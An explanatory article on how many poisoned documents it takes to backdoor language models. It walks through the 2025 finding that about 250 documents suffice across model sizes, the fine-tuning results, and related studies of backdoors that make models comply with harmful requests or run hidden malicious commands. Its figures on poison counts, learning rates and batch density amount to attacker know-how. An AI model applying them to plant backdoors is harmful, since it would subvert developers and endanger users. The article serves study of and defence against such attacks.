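# How many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model as models and training data grow

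## What is a backdoor planted through training data, and why was the attack measured as a percentage?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web, and adjust the program to improve its predictions. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can publish something that may end up in the training data. Data poisoning means altering part of that data to change how the trained model behaves. Often the poisoner wants to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a string of characters.

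Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned text needed to plant a backdoor as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 250 documents were enough for one simple backdoor, in models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than twenty. This was news because of how developers train these models and what researchers had assumed when they used a percentage.

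### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which may be single characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Researchers also measure training data in tokens, and large models train on trillions of them.

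A model's size is a separate number, the count of its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A "13B" model has 13 billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers slightly with each batch of text to reduce the model's prediction errors.

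Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Automated crawlers collect web pages, developers filter them and remove duplicates, and the training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant or agent. These include supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

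Pretraining and post-training differ in who can tamper with them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that an outsider can put text on the web, whereas attacks on post-training assume an attacker who can modify a stage that ordinary web users cannot reach. Companies also tend to check their post-training data closely, often by hand. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), judged manual checking infeasible for datasets with billions of samples, such as pretraining corpora. They knew of no real attack on such a dataset at the time, and most of the evidence on the subject comes from researchers who poison their own models.

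### A backdoor is not a broken model

The earliest poisoning attacks aimed at general damage. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later, researchers added junk messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning. It degrades a model more or less indiscriminately, so it usually shows up in ordinary measures of performance.

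Backdoors came later, in 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and gave those pictures a false label. The trained classifier then assigned that label to any picture with the patch.

Much of the research on backdoors planted during language model pretraining has used a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model answer in gibberish when the trigger is present and normally when it is absent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted such backdoors and gave poisoned and clean models the same prompts without the trigger. They could not tell the two apart by how often the output was gibberish. A developer who does not know the trigger can therefore run the standard tests and find nothing wrong.

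A backdoor stays hidden because it does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, but this also means the attacker has to get the trigger into one. In its survey of attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers, NIST identifies backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. Controlling the input is easy when the attacker is the person typing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also describe a publisher that places the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot that retrieves a page produces nonsense instead of a summary.

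One of the attacks tested had no trigger. It trained models to favour one product over another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for any user who asked. This is poisoning but not a backdoor, and the two may not need the same amount of text.

Researchers mostly measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the percentage of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. Calculating this rate requires a rule for which answers count. For gibberish, Zhang and colleagues counted answers with a perplexity above 100. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a second language model assigns to the average token, so a value above 100 means that the average token had a probability below about 1%.

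### What the attacker can do and know

In security research, a threat model is a description of an assumed attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is an outsider who can only insert documents, with any content, into the pretraining corpus, up to some budget. The attacker does not control the order in which training reaches the documents, does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and has no influence on post-training. In keeping with these limits, none of the poisoned documents in the experiments used the chat format of the model under attack.

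Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed amount of the training data. They also require the attack to stay hidden, so when the trigger is absent, the model must behave and perform as it would have without the attack.

The important difference between these two attackers is the unit of their budget. Zhang's attacker has a poison share, the fraction of all training data that is poisoned. (Papers often call it the poisoning rate.) Souly's has a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. Data the attacker has not altered is clean data. Either unit works for a single corpus, since multiplying the share by the size of the corpus gives the amount of poison. The choice matters when corpora differ in size, because ten thousand documents could be a noticeable part of a small corpus and a tiny part of a large one.

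Both threat models also assume that the poison is already in the corpus. In practice, a crawler has to find the attacker's page, and the page has to pass the filters. If a published document has probability *p* of reaching the final training corpus (the admission probability), an attacker who needs *n* documents there must publish about *n*/*p* of them. The admission probability therefore affects leverage, the effect an attacker obtains per unit of money, effort or access used. Experiments in which researchers insert the poison themselves cannot measure this probability.

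### Why the corpus grows with the model

If all models trained on the same amount of text, it would hardly matter whether poisoned documents were measured as a share of the training data or as a count. For a while that was nearly the case. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) listed the largest models of the day. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with 530 billion parameters trained on 270 billion tokens. Developers were using extra computing power to make models larger, in line with an influential 2020 estimate that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much training data.

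Hoffmann and colleagues thought this was a mistake and trained over 400 models to check, varying both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. One of their three methods fits a formula to the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. The compute *C* that a run consumes is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, say *C* = *cND*, so on a fixed budget a developer can shrink one penalty only by enlarging the other. Substituting *D* = *C*/(*cN*) and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best ratio of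 tokens to parameters:

$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{c}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Empirically, α and β are almost equal, so the exponent on compute is close to zero and the best ratio stays about the same as the budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values of α and β near 0.35 and a *B* about 2.85 times *A*, which produce the familiar ratio of 20.

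The other two methods agreed closely, and the practical advice was to double the training tokens when doubling the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, was a quarter of the size, and outperformed it on nearly every task they tried. Models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter are therefore called Chinchilla-optimal, and their training data grows in proportion to their size.

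Not all developers follow the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. The ratio of twenty is best treated as a rough guide. For poisoning, the important point is that bigger models are trained on more text, and deliberate overtraining adds to it.

### The 0.1% convention

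Researchers reported poisoning as a fraction of the training data well before anyone poisoned a pretraining run. A fraction makes sense for attacks meant to cause general damage, because the bad examples have to outweigh the good ones. NIST notes that attackers who only mislabel examples may need to do so for a large percentage of them to ruin a classifier. Souly and colleagues observe that papers on post-training also mostly reported a ratio.

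Zhang and colleagues also measured the poison as a percentage in the first study to pretrain language models from scratch on poisoned corpora and then put them through post-training. Their standard budget was 0.1%, or a billion attacker-chosen tokens for every trillion in the corpus. They had reason to think an attacker could achieve this. Carlini's group had earlier estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic snapshots that dataset builders use, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data of OLMo, an open-source model. Multiplying the two gives a little under 0.3% of the corpus from Wikipedia alone. That share depends on the corpus, and if the rest of it grew tenfold while Wikipedia did not, the same edits would make up only about a tenth as large a share.

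The experiment used OLMo's training code and five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full dataset, so the 0.1% budget came to 100 million poisoned tokens. The researchers tested four attacks: the gibberish backdoor, one that made the model repeat its prompt (useful for stealing confidential instructions), one meant to stop the model from refusing requests, and the manipulation of beliefs, which used no trigger. Three of the four still had a measurable effect after post-training. The researchers also lowered the budget for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps, and it still worked at 0.001%.

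Training every model size on the same 100 billion tokens kept the cost down, but it makes the result hard to extend to larger models. The smallest model got about 165 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. More importantly, because the corpus size was fixed, every cut in the poisoned share cut the number of poisoned tokens by the same proportion. The lowest budget that clearly worked was 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

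Readers who took the percentage as the requirement could still extrapolate to larger models. The number of poisoned documents then rises quickly, because Chinchilla-optimal corpora grow with model size. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, or about 1,260 words of ordinary English. The table below shows how many documents of that length make up 0.1% of each corpus. The first four rows are the model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, and the last is Chinchilla.

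| Parameters | Corpus at 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1% of the corpus | Documents of 1,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 40 million tokens | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 140 million tokens | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | about 155,000 |
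| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.4 billion tokens | about 833,000 |

One person could conceivably get 7,100 documents onto the web. Getting 155,000 into a corpus would be much harder, and it is harder still to imagine an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed placing 833,000. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, objected that measuring poison as a percentage led to experiments with volumes that "would likely never exist in reality". If an attack does need a fixed share of the corpus, and the corpus grows with the model while the attacker's means stay the same, each new generation of models is safer from that attacker than the last.

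Zhang and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. They called the effect of model size an open question, and saw a pattern in only one of their attacks, the prompt-repeating one, which seemed to work better on larger models. The reassurance came from measuring the poison as a percentage, and it rested on three premises. The first, that the corpus grows, is supported by hundreds of training runs. The second, that the attacker's means are fixed, is an assumption that is reasonable for a lone individual but less so for a government. The third, that the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, had no such support at the scale of pretraining, where nobody had yet varied the size of the corpus while holding the amount of poison constant.

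Because researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, they had not trained larger and larger models on proportionally larger corpora, with the same number of poisoned documents in each, to see whether the backdoor weakens as the amount of clean text grows.

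## What did the 2025 pretraining experiments find?

Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich ran this experiment and announced the results on 9 October 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes the project as the largest study of data poisoning so far. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, but 100 were not.

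### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal corpora of 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. A set of 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Zhang and colleagues got a gibberish backdoor to work with poisoned shares as low as 0.001%, which is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13B model's data.

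When models and training data grow together, extra clean text might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document. If these effects cancelled out, the number of documents needed would look constant even though both mattered. To separate them, the researchers also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text, which gave the 600M model 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens and the 2B model 20, 40 and 80 billion. In total, the experiment had eight pairings of model and corpus, each with three poison counts, for 24 configurations. The researchers trained each configuration with three random seeds, which determine chance factors such as a model's starting parameters, to measure how much results vary by chance across the resulting 72 models.

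Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and switched to random tokens after the trigger. A model that learns to predict such documents also learns to write gibberish after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had formatted their poison as chat transcripts and tested the models after post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't use chat transcripts, and they tested the pretrained models directly, at regular intervals during training. They chose gibberish largely because it can be tested this way, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only show up reliably after the model is fine-tuned for the task.

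### How perplexity measures gibberish

For the test, the researchers took 300 excerpts of ordinary text from outside the training data. Each model continued every excerpt with and without the trigger at the end, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. The exact formula for a text of *T* tokens is

$$\text{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

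where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that a language model gives to token number *t* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. Fluent text scores low because each word is fairly easy to guess from the words before it.

Without the trigger, the 600M model's continuations scored about 25 to 50, and the larger models' continuations mostly scored below 30. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by then. For a model that normally scores 25, a rise of 50 lowers the typical probability of a token from 4% to 1.3%.

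The measure is an average over many continuations, so it does not give an attack success rate. A rise of 240 could mean that every triggered continuation was moderately garbled, or that half were badly garbled and the rest were fine. A rise of several hundred does not mean the text is pure noise, because tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would score at least 100,000 on average. The threshold of 50 is useful only once a model has learned to write. Near the start of training, the 600M model's triggered text scored 200 to 350, even in the runs with 100 poisoned documents, which never produced a backdoor. The score then dropped to between 50 and 100 and climbed again only in the runs with enough poison.

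This affects how much meaning one should read into a difference between, say, 240 and 450, but it doesn't affect the main verdict, because the final results were far from the threshold. In the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, triggered and untriggered text differed by more than 200 at the end of training.

### Near-constant, with an exception at the small end

The table gives the results for 250 poisoned documents in models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The values in the last two columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's published curves.

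| Parameters | Corpus | Share taken by 250 documents | Point in training when perplexity began to rise | Rise at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |

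The heading in Anthropic's post, "Model size does not matter for poisoning success", is a little too strong for the runs with 250 documents. The 600M model learned the backdoor later than the others and ended with about half the rise, even though it trained on the least clean text. If clean text diluted the poison, the 13B model should have been the hardest to backdoor, since its corpus was more than 20 times larger. The other three models showed no clear trend, and the 2B model learned the backdoor fastest.

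With 500 documents, the differences between models mostly disappeared. All four curves stayed near zero for the first 20% to 25% of training, climbed steeply together, and finished between about 355 and 460, with the two smaller models slightly higher. After the climb, the curves fluctuated between roughly 300 and 630, so a final gap of about 100 is little evidence of a real difference. "Near-constant", the term in the paper's title, seems to me an accurate summary of the two sets of runs.

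For every model size tested, the smallest number of poisoned documents that works is more than 100 and at most 250. The researchers tried no numbers in between. This range rules out the old assumption that an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus. The 600M model needed more than 100 documents, so under that assumption the 13B model would have needed more than 2,100, but it needed at most 250.

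One can put a rough ceiling on how fast the requirement might be growing. Suppose that the number of documents needed, *n*, grows as some power of the corpus size *D*:

$$n \propto D^{\gamma}$$

A fixed share corresponds to γ = 1 and a fixed count to γ = 0. Between the smallest and the largest model, *D* grew by a factor of about 21.7, while *n* grew by a factor of less than 250/100 = 2.5. So

$$\gamma < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30$$

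Even at this ceiling, doubling both the model's size and its training data would require only about 23% more poisoned documents. The true figure is probably lower, because the ceiling assumes that the 13B model was harder to backdoor than the 600M model, while the curves suggest it was easier.

When perplexity rose is better evidence than how high it ended up. In the 7B and 13B models, it rose sharply after the model had seen between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500. In the 13B model, the 125th poisoned document arrives on average after 130 billion tokens if there are 250 in the corpus, and after 65 billion if there are 500. Doubling the clean text per poisoned document therefore made hardly any difference to how many poisoned documents it took. This also explains why 100 documents failed, because those runs ended just before the backdoor usually appeared.

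The result also held when model size was fixed and the usual amount of data was halved or doubled. On all three corpora, the 600M model's climb began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the 2B model's after roughly 100 to 200. The height that the 2B model reached varied between corpora, but it did not fall steadily as the clean text increased. These runs cover only a fourfold range of data, so they could miss a slow dilution. But they make it unlikely that the larger models' size hid a strong dilution in the main experiment.

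### Resuming the training of Pythia

Pretraining 72 models takes a lot of compute, and it still leaves open whether the result depends on the choice of gibberish or on how the poison is spread through training. To study this with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open-source family of models. Pythia's developers published the code and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so anyone can resume the original run from a checkpoint with different data.

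The backdoor in these experiments made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Switching languages is a more specific change than collapsing into gibberish, and it leaves the text coherent. The team would have preferred a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but its success can't be measured in a pretrained model, which has had no training to refuse and continues harmful text with more harmful text anyway. A language switch is easy to detect, however capable the model is. It also allows a true attack success rate, since each continuation either switches to German or does not.

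A gradient step is the small adjustment that training makes to the parameters after each batch of text. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of text. Starting from the halfway point of the original run, the researchers varied the proportion of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). When they plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned sequences the model had trained on, runs with poison shares from 0.1% to 5% fell on roughly the same curve. A run at 0.1% needs about 50 times as much text as a run at 5% to reach the same number of poisoned sequences, and the extra clean text made little difference.

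The paper describes this experiment inconsistently, giving the length of the resumed runs as 100 steps in one passage and 300 in another. The listed settings would also put the poison share between 2% and 50% of sequences, but the paper reports 0.1% to 5%, a range that must come from another way of counting or from further runs. The exact shares are therefore hard to check, but this does not undermine the overlap of the curves.

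### Documents or gradient steps?

Only the number of poisoned documents mattered, with one exception. The attack needed more poisoned sequences in total when each batch contained a higher proportion of them. The frequency of poisoned batches had no such effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. At a density of 50%, 512 poisoned sequences fit in a single Pythia batch and contribute to only one step, while at 10% they are spread over five. The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because the backdoor took slightly fewer steps to learn with denser batches. The researchers left the hypothesis for future work.

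The from-scratch results may reflect the number of gradient steps that include a poisoned document, rather than the number of poisoned documents. If those models trained with batches about the size of Pythia's, roughly two million tokens, the 13B model's corpus would fill some 124,000 batches, and 250 documents scattered at random would almost all land in different ones. Even in the 600M model's 5,700 or so batches, only a handful would share a batch. The two counts would be practically the same, so these runs could not show which one matters. The distinction is unimportant for an attacker whose pages are scattered through a web-scale corpus, but it matters more for interpreting experiments in which researchers feed a model concentrated poison.

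One experiment tested whether a model is harder to backdoor after it has trained on more clean text. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a 143,000-batch run and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences. The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments a model makes in training, usually falls towards the end of a run, so the researchers used the same low rate for all three checkpoints to keep the comparison fair. Every checkpoint reached a high attack success rate after four batches, though the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the attack took about the same number of batches, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

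Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about sixteen times the 250 documents in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the two backdoors differ, but one would expect a large excess if packing many poisoned sequences into one step wastes most of them.

The researchers also searched for a formula that would describe the success rate in the Pythia experiments, and found one in which the amount of clean data does not appear:

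$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula fits the checkpoint results only if β counts fully poisoned batches. It then gives a success rate of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so this one is useful for summarizing the data but not for extrapolating beyond it. In their fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and a similar search for a formula found only a very weak dependence on dataset size.

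The German backdoor was also fairly hard to notice. Without the trigger, the models kept writing English. They sometimes switched to German on strings that merely resembled the trigger, but this largely stopped after some further training on clean text. One backdoored model, trained on five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones, scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks. Clean training also slowly weakened the backdoor.

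### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while large commercial models train on trillions. The study's 20-fold range of sizes is wide enough to reject the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after another 40-fold increase. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew at the ceiling of γ = 0.30, an attacker would have to plant about 750 in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 9,600 to keep the same share as in the 13B model. This estimate assumes that the pattern continues, which nobody has tested at that scale. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

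The behaviours were simple as well. The model only had to switch abruptly to gibberish or German in response to one fixed string, and the gibberish test closely resembled the poisoned documents, with ordinary text followed by the trigger. More harmful behaviour may need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a malicious command had a 0% success rate with 250 poisoned documents, in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Those models had also been through post-training, which Souly and colleagues left out of their main experiment. When they simulated it on their poisoned Pythia models, the German backdoor almost vanished.

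All the models the team pretrained from scratch were dense transformers, in which every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. The experiments do not show whether the same number of poisoned documents would backdoor those models.

Although several institutions took part, one team trained all 72 models using the same training setup. The agentic study, which did train larger models on larger corpora, shares two authors with the 2025 paper and tested a different backdoor, so it is not an independent replication.

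## Does a fixed number also suffice in fine-tuning and in other kinds of model?

When Souly and colleagues repeated their experiments in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as the clean data grew a hundredfold. That holds for a given model, behaviour and training recipe. Across different ones, the number has ranged from about 15 to about 1,000, and an attack that only just works can fail when developers add clean data. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, sometimes only a few thousand examples, and outside contractors often write some of the examples. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, although researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning web pages.

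### A hundred times more clean data

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta that already refused harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply when the trigger was present. The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. The model trained on each example once, and the researchers took the median of five runs for each setting.

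When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack success rate. The models also kept refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger. One model, trained on a dataset of 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not.

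This is a weaker test of dilution than it seems. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so only the harmless instructions increased. Harmless instructions have little bearing on how a model should treat harmful requests, so adding many of them would probably not interfere much with the backdoor.

The language-switching experiment does not have this problem. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo, an older chat model, to answer in German after the trigger. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, so they trained the model against answering in German when the trigger was absent. The datasets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of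 the largest.

If the number needed grows as a power γ of the dataset size, as in the calculation for pretraining, these results give

$$\gamma \le \frac{\ln(90/50)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.13$$

This ceiling is less than half of the 0.30 for the pretraining runs, but it is based on few runs. Training on 100,000 examples was expensive, so the researchers ran most of those settings only once.

The researchers also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the backdoor for harmful requests. Dataset size again mattered little, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish how its service fine-tunes models, so they could not tell whether the training method, the learning rate or the size of the model caused the difference.

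In all of these runs, the poisoned examples were scattered at random through the data. The amount of clean data mattered more when the poisoned examples came last. Llama models first trained on about 10,000 clean examples needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor than those first trained on 1,000. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this result, which differs from their finding that Pythia checkpoints learned the backdoor equally fast however much clean text they had seen.

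### A formula that grows as log log n

The researchers summarised these results with the same kind of formula search as for Pythia, predicting the attack success rate (ASR) from the dataset size *n* and the number of poisoned examples β. For Llama, the search returned

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 86%. Solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples that a chosen success rate requires:

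$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/\text{ASR})}{\ln (1/0.86)}$$

The dataset size appears only in ln ln *n*, which grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln *n* from 6.9 to 11.5, a factor of 5/3. The numerator therefore rises by ln(5/3), or 0.51, and dividing by ln(1/0.86), or 0.15, gives 3.4. So 100 times more clean data requires only about three more poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the requirement rises from about 30 to about 34.

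The formula for German answers in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar form:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here the same hundredfold increase adds about five examples. But this formula reaches 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the paper reports that the models needed 50 to 90. This gap is hard to reconcile with the stated average error of less than one percentage point. The Llama formula has a similar flaw, because it can never exceed 86%, but the model described above reached 96%.

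The researchers' warning about the Pythia formula applies to these formulas too, because small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations allowed in the search, can produce a different equation. Their selection rule also favoured formulas that contain the dataset size, so its presence in the equation is weak evidence that it matters. The fits support the claim that the number needed hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They are poor evidence for log log growth in particular, because a power law with an exponent of about 0.02 would predict almost the same numbers as the Llama formula over that range.

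### The training recipe and the behaviour matter more

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. OpenAI's service lets customers multiply its learning rate by a chosen factor. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success when the multiplier was 16, and 90 when it was 1. A 16-fold change in the learning rate therefore changed the requirement 4.5-fold, while a 100-fold change in dataset size changed it less than twofold. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

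Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, had already observed this in a different family of models. They used 100 poisoned examples to make a 3-billion-parameter model judge negative texts as positive whenever a chosen phrase appeared. After ten passes through the training data, the model misjudged 92.8% of such texts. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered this to 29.9%, and stopping after two passes lowered it to 21.4%. These changes also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, by 8.0% and 4.5% respectively.

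A poison count therefore means little without the training details. Studies differ in learning rate and in the number of passes over the data, and training on an example ten times is not equivalent to training on it once.

The studies also differ in what the backdoor does, and the lowest numbers come from simple changes in the output. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a sharp threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor whose immediate effect was a one-word agreement to a harmful request. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. As in the Llama experiment, the number of refusals matched the number of poisoned examples.

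A more complicated behaviour took far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to add a hidden malicious command to the legitimate commands it ran for a user. Across 161 training runs, they varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when these made up nearly half of the data, which is strong evidence that poisoning a fixed share of the data is not enough. The clean data varied only fourfold, though, so the experiment could not have detected a slow rise in the number needed as clean data grows.

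In the hardest case, the poisoned examples did not show the behaviour at all. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers while under an instruction to use German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on a mix of these poisoned lists, each paired with a request containing a trigger name, and clean lists written without the instruction. The copy learned to answer general questions in German when the name appeared, although its fine-tuning data contained no German words. With 100,000 clean lists, this took about 500 poisoned ones, and the effect was still weak.

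| Experiment | Behaviour | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Tan and colleagues, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Agreeing in one word | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total | About 50 for nearly 100% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Running a hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more, for 90% |
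| Clarke and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Answering in German, learned from number lists | 100,000 clean examples | 500 for 18%, 1,500 for 70% |

Differences in behaviour do not explain the whole spread, because the recipes, models and definitions of success also differ. But an attacker or a defender cannot apply the number from one row to another.

Clarke and colleagues also found that the minimum number of poisoned examples depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced no backdoor in any of nine runs, while batches of 256 produced a weak one in two of three runs. This cannot be a general rule, since Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of one and needed far fewer poisoned examples.

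### When a threshold only looks constant

Four years before the pretraining study, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found an attack on image models that seemed not to depend on the size of the dataset. They attacked models like CLIP, which train on captioned pictures from the internet and learn to represent a picture and its caption by similar lists of numbers. The trigger was a small patch on the image, as in the 2017 attack on image classifiers.

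The two researchers trained models on between 50,000 and 3 million captioned images. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was equally strong at every size. With 75, it was just as strong up to about a million images but weaker at two and three million.

Training enough models to estimate an attack success rate would have taken too much compute, so they instead scored how much more similar two patched images were to the model than two ordinary images, relative to the usual variation. They showed that more similar images were much more likely to receive the same label. The score is a reasonable stand-in for the success rate, but it doesn't measure what percentage of attacks would have failed at three million images.

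If Carlini and Terzis had tested only 300 poisoned examples, the number needed would have looked independent of dataset size. Their run with 75 shows that it was not, at least near the minimum. An attack that uses more poison than it needs can be diluted somewhat with no visible drop in success, so a constant success rate as the dataset grows is informative only if the poison count is close to the smallest that works.

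Their results are even consistent with the attack needing a fixed share of the training data. The 75 examples worked when they made up 0.0075% of the data but failed at about 0.004%. The 300 examples were never tested below 0.01%, their share of the largest dataset. Testing them at about 0.004% would have taken a dataset of about 8 million images. A minimum share of, say, 0.005% would therefore fit both curves.

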